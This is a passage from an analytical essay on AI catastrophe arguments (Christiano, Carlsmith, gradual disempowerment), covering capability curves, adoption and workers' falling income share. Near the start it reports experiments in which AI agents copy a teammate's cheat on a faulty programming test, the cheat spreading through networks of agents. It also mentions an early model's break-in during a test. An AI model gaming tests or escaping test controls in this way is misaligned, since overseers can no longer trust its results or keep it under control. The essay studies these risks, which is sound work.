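| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The teammate's cheat could have influenced agents by suggesting that cheating was allowed or by showing them how to do it. Vaid separated the two by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When he added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Approval mattered, but most agents still copied a working method without it.

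He also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents could slow the spread. In a smaller experiment, one cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and two after a second.

The results are less alarming in other respects. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Another team, however, had found an older Claude model more likely to copy cheats than one of OpenAI's. The habit also didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

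Cheating on a test is also very different from seeking power. The experiments are relevant to Christiano's account because the catastrophe he describes requires many systems to fail together, and the experiments show one way that could happen. A developer who tested these agents one at a time would have measured a cheating rate of 7% and could have badly misjudged how often a team of them would cheat. The models didn't change during the experiments, so this risk doesn't depend on further progress.

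### Two thresholds under four curves

The verdicts below assume that Carlsmith's other premises are true, and they apply to his conclusion that AI systems permanently disempower humanity.

| Curve | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Continued exponential | holds |
| Logistic, ceiling above c2 | holds with a changed date |
| Logistic, ceiling between c1 and c2 | fails, though very costly incidents are possible |
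| Logistic, ceiling below c1 | fails |
| Piecewise, slower after a break | holds with a changed date, and is less likely |
| Stalled | fails, if today's systems are below c2 |

A slowdown alone is unlikely to delay the predicted outcome past 2070, because even at half the present pace there is time for more than 70 doublings before then. A critic therefore has to argue that progress will level off below c2, which is hard because nobody knows where c2 is.

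A slower curve changes the date, but it also gives people more time to correct faults. Suppose the extra time lowered the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 50% and that of the fifth from 40% to 25%. The risk, given that APS systems arrive, would then fall from 7.9% to 3.8%. These reductions are invented, and they would be smaller if most of the serious faults stayed hidden. Versions of the argument that require one dominant project or almost no warning weaken much more, and could fail altogether on a steady half-speed curve.

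If the progress curve stalls, the risk depends on how dangerous existing systems are. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model was responsible for the January break-in, which nobody had yet discovered. The break-in happened in a test without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't contradict METR's conclusion, but it shows that the absence of publicly known incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

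Later models are more capable, and companies and governments could keep relying on them more during a stall. Christiano's point of no return depends both on how much control people have handed to AI systems and on how capable those systems are, so c2 could fall towards the frontier even after capabilities stopped rising. But developers would have years to study the same models and train out their faults, and those models still fail at many of the longer tasks people give them. A takeover by systems no better than today's therefore looks very unlikely, though people who kept handing over decisions could lose influence without any system seeking power.

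## Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread them. If AI can supply the work, the revenue and the ideas more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Institutions could then drift away from what people want, even if every AI system in them did exactly what its owner asked.

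Christiano gave an earlier form of this argument in the first half of *What failure looks like*, which he called "going out with a whimper". AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that are quick to measure, such as a company's profits or the number of reported crimes. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them. People would fix the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated to understand. Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

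### Pay, taxes and orders

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep institutions serving them. People can act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence because institutions can't run without their labour and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and most consumers get their money by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but someone has to know what to calculate. AI may learn to do both, and money would then stop flowing mainly to workers. Companies that held back from using AI would lose business to competitors that used it. People would also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI might soon take over, so fewer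 skilled people would be left to compete with it.

Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have a reason to educate them and keep them productive. States funded by oil revenue have less reason to, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI profits could have the same effect. Rulers also depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that check and could make protest much less effective.

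The cultural mechanism is harder to test. A belief or custom that badly damaged the people who held it used to die out with them, which limited how much harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and learn from one another's output could keep such an idea going. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

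Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money just when the state stopped depending on them for taxes. Regulating AI-made culture would also give governments more control over what voters believe. Companies that had grown rich from AI could spend more on lobbying and advertising, and a country that held back on AI could fall behind its rivals.

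These links can also help people. Voters who still have influence over their government can use it to protect their influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people can still intervene, so their argument is mostly a reason to do so early.

Gradual loss of influence could take two forms. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Owning shares might not be enough to protect people. England's landed aristocracy, for example, began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

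### Adoption continues after capability stalls

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The criticism is partly right, because the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues requires AI to become competitive with people in almost every role, and a stall could prevent that. But once AI reaches that level, the loss of influence comes from organisations adopting it, which requires no further progress.

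Let s be the share of all work that AI can do, and let a be the share of that work that organisations have handed over to it. AI then does s·a of all work. If capability stalls, s stays constant, but a can keep rising.

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that organisations have handed over 10% of the work AI can do, and that adoption follows a logistic curve with a rate of 0.3 a year. After t years,

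a = 1/(1 + 9·e^(−0.3·t)).

Adoption reaches one half when 9·e^(−0.3·t) equals 1, so t = ln 9/0.3, or about 7.3 years. It reaches 90% after twice as long. The next table shows the share of all work AI would do if models never improved again.

| Share of work AI can do | At the stall | After 7.3 years | After 14.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 15% | 27% |
| 60% | 6% | 30% | 54% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 47.5% | 85.5% |

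AI's share of the work grows ninefold in every row. Adoption is fastest at the halfway point, so workplaces would change most quickly seven years after the models last improved. But s is a ceiling on AI's share of the work, so in the first row AI never does as much as a third of it.

The rate of 0.3 is a guess, and the timing depends heavily on it. Doubling it brings the halfway point forward to 3.7 years, while a rate of 0.055 pushes it back to 40 years. The curve also assumes that organisations eventually hand over everything AI can do. Laws that reserve some jobs for people, or customers who prefer human workers, would reduce the maximum share handed over.

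### Whether institutions would use the time

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also expect AI to spread slowly, and they find this reassuring. After a method is invented, someone has to build useful products with it, and organisations have to change how they work, which takes decades. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity figures. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

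In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they would expect slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, because people don't always use the tools they have access to. Almost a year after reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect progress to depend on repeated feedback from real use. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with AI 2027, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory.

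In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They argue that companies will want this human control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They take inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy seriously, but think these risks are unlikely to be existential.

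Both sides therefore expect gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will use the time to adapt, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think institutions will have less and less reason to adapt in people's favour. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a slow transformation can still be different in kind from earlier ones. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks what people would do if machines replaced that work too.

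Jobs supervising AI might preserve people's bargaining power, but there may not be enough of them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if a person had to approve every decision, the approval would usually become a formality or the system would lose out to less safe competitors. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. These could let a small staff keep AI under control, and everyone else's work might still become unnecessary.

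Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples are mixed evidence. Self-driving car companies with poor safety records mostly fell behind, because it is easy to see who caused a crash. With social media, researchers still dispute which harms the platforms caused, and regulators have been slow to act. A gradual loss of influence would be much more like the social media case. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't address what happens when governments no longer need soldiers who can refuse orders.

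Slow adoption makes the argument less worrying but doesn't refute it, because Kulveit and colleagues never relied on speed.

### Workers' falling share of US income

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, their share of national income should fall, and in the United States it is falling. The official figure was a record low of 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares this with 63.9% at the start of 2000. A different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year this measure is below half since records began in 1929.

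Most of this decline came too early for today's AI to have caused it. Barr, a Federal Reserve official quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), dates the start of the fall to 2001. A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows the official measure mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so well over half of the 11-point fall since 2000 had happened by the early 2010s.

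The recent fall in the labour share is harder to explain. That share is hourly pay divided by the value of what workers produce in an hour, so it falls whenever output per hour grows faster than pay, whatever the cause and even if pay is rising. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) reports that this happened in the second quarter. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who says the productivity gains so far predate AI. Phillips points to workers' loss of bargaining power since the pandemic, when employers were briefly desperate for staff.

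AI may still have contributed. Phillips notes that some researchers think it is already squeezing pay. It could also lower the labour share without replacing anyone, because the AI boom has sharply increased corporate profits. If a chip company's profits double while everyone else's pay and profits stay the same, workers' share of total income falls.

The labour share fell by 0.9 points in a single quarter of 2026, compared with an average of about 0.4 points a year since 2000. One quarter is too little to show a new trend, and the national figure can't show what caused the fall. Better evidence of AI's effect would be a faster fall in industries that use AI heavily than in similar ones that don't. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from both labour and capital.

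### How much work AI would have to take over

Kulveit and colleagues leave open the point at which human influence becomes critically weak. For the economic mechanism, that point is probably close to full automation. In their simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do them all.

For example, suppose each product requires ten different tasks, and each task takes a person one day. There are 100 workers, and companies own enough computers to do 400 tasks a day.

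| Tasks AI can do | Products a day | Workers needed for the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| 6 of 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 8 of 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 9 of 10 | 50 | 50 |
| All 10 | 50 | none |

Until AI can do eight of the ten tasks, the economy needs every worker for the rest, and each worker supports more output than before. Once AI can do nine, half the workers have to compete with machines for work, which lowers everyone's pay.

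A stall at nine tasks would eventually undo some of this damage. Companies would keep buying computers, and once they owned enough for 900 tasks a day, they would again need all 100 people for the tenth task. This assumes the tenth task is essential. If customers accepted products made without it, pay might never recover.

Political influence could weaken much earlier, because a government needs to automate only certain jobs to rely less on its police and soldiers. But if people still did most of the work, the government would depend on them for revenue, and a general strike could hurt it. Partial automation could therefore do very serious harm by making repression easier, without making people permanently powerless.

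Today's AI is far less capable than the full argument requires. OpenAI's agents still fail at many of the tasks its researchers delegate to them, and much of the economy is physical work. The verdicts below apply to a permanent loss of human influence and assume that Kulveit and colleagues are right about the incentives.

| Curve | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Continued exponential | holds, once AI can also do most physical work |
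| Logistic, ceiling above nearly all work | holds with a changed date |
| Logistic, ceiling well below that | fails, though some influence is lost |
| Piecewise, slower after a break | holds with a changed date |
| Stalled at today's level | fails, though adoption keeps growing for years |

If progress stalled at today's level, AI could still spread through offices, media and surveillance. People would lose some jobs and some influence, but employers and governments would still need most people.

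A later stall could come too late to help. If models stopped improving once they could do 95% of all work, including policing and soldiering, the adoption curve in the example would bring AI's actual share of work to 80% about 13 years later. Voters would have several elections to respond, but their bargaining power would shrink throughout that time.
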